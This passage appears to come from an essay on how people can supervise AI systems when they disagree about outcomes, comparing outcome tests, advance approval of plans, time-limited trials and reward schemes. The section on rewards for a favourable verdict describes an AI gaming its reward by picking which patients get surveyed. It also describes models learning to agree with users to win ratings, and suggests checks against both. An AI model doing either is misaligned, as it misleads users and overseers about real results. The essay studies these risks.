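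These tests can rule out a system's worst results and expose its bad forecasts, but they leave many other results unranked, including New York with the toll and New York without it. A developer could use them to decide whether to withdraw a system, but they aren't enough on their own to train the system to pursue a single best outcome.

### Approving plans in advance

If people can't agree on results, they might do better to judge plans. Ought had other reasons for preferring to supervise an AI system's reasoning, and psychological research on people gives that preference some support. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that compare people who must justify how they decide with people who must answer for the results. Those who had to justify their process were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project, searched for information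 more thoroughly, and estimated probabilities more accurately.

People who answered for outcomes, however, did better on some tasks that called for holistic judgment, and were more willing to depart from the rules the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues also warn that laboratory experiments may overstate the benefits of process accountability. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods their evaluators favoured, so they had to think carefully about how to defend themselves. In an organisation with established procedures, people might just follow those procedures, including the bad ones.

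The evidence is of limited use here because the participants were mostly trying to match a known standard, such as a statistical forecast or an expert's answer. The experiments compare ways of reaching an agreed goal, so they don't show how to approve a plan when the supervisors want different things.

Such supervisors would probably just disagree earlier, but that can still be an improvement. Boston's families objected while the schedule was only a document, so nobody had to reverse a change that children had already adapted to. Objecting early matters most when the result would be irreversible. But people must then rely on forecasts of the results and of their own reactions. Judging by the polls in New York, some voters may have warmed to the toll once they had lived with it, and a vote in December 2024 might have stopped it.

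A trial with a fixed end date is a reasonable compromise for reversible decisions. The new distance rule for lungs will lapse in May 2027 unless the OPTN's Board acts, so its supporters will have to make their case again with real figures. They will still need a criterion for judging those figures. By then some hospitals may depend on the new rule, which would give them a reason to treat it as the baseline.

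### Rewards for a favourable verdict

A system rewarded according to a verdict can raise its reward by improving the result or by influencing the verdict. The simplest way to influence the verdict is to choose the judges. Suppose an AI system manages the clinic's opening hours and is rewarded according to a patient survey. Of 100 patients, 60 like the new hours and 40 dislike them, so a survey of all of them would show 60% approval. If the system hands out the survey at the front desk, and 30 of the unhappy patients have stopped coming, approval rises to 86% (60 of 70) even though no patient is better off.

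A model could also persuade the judges, or just agree with them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others in which human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that did not. Training on such ratings teaches a model to please whoever is judging it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small test of their own, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view on disputed questions without giving good reasons for the change. Newer models have replaced both, so the test shows what this kind of training can do but doesn't show how today's models behave.

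Vishwarupe and colleagues want to measure whether a model changes its position because of a new argument or because the user insisted. They admit that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that this too is open to dispute. An overseer could run a similar check on human judges by letting them hear a critic's reply to the system's account of its results, then seeing whether they keep their verdict. This would make it harder for the system to win the judges over with a one-sided story, though it wouldn't make them agree with each other.

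Utah took sensible precautions against this kind of influence. Education Week (2013) reports that the designers wanted repayment terms that gave nobody a financial reason to steer children into or out of special education. Schools decided who needed special education without knowing which children counted as high-risk, and only the evaluator had the test scores. An AI developer could do something similar by having an outside body draw a random sample of affected people and keep their names from the system.

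The precautions did less to protect the choice of measure. The evaluator, Mark Innocenti, had helped develop the financial model and later co-wrote the account of its success with Dubno and Terpstra. Goldman had helped refine the model before it lent any money. The investors had influenced the definition of success before the first child took the vocabulary test, though none of this shows that the figures were wrong.
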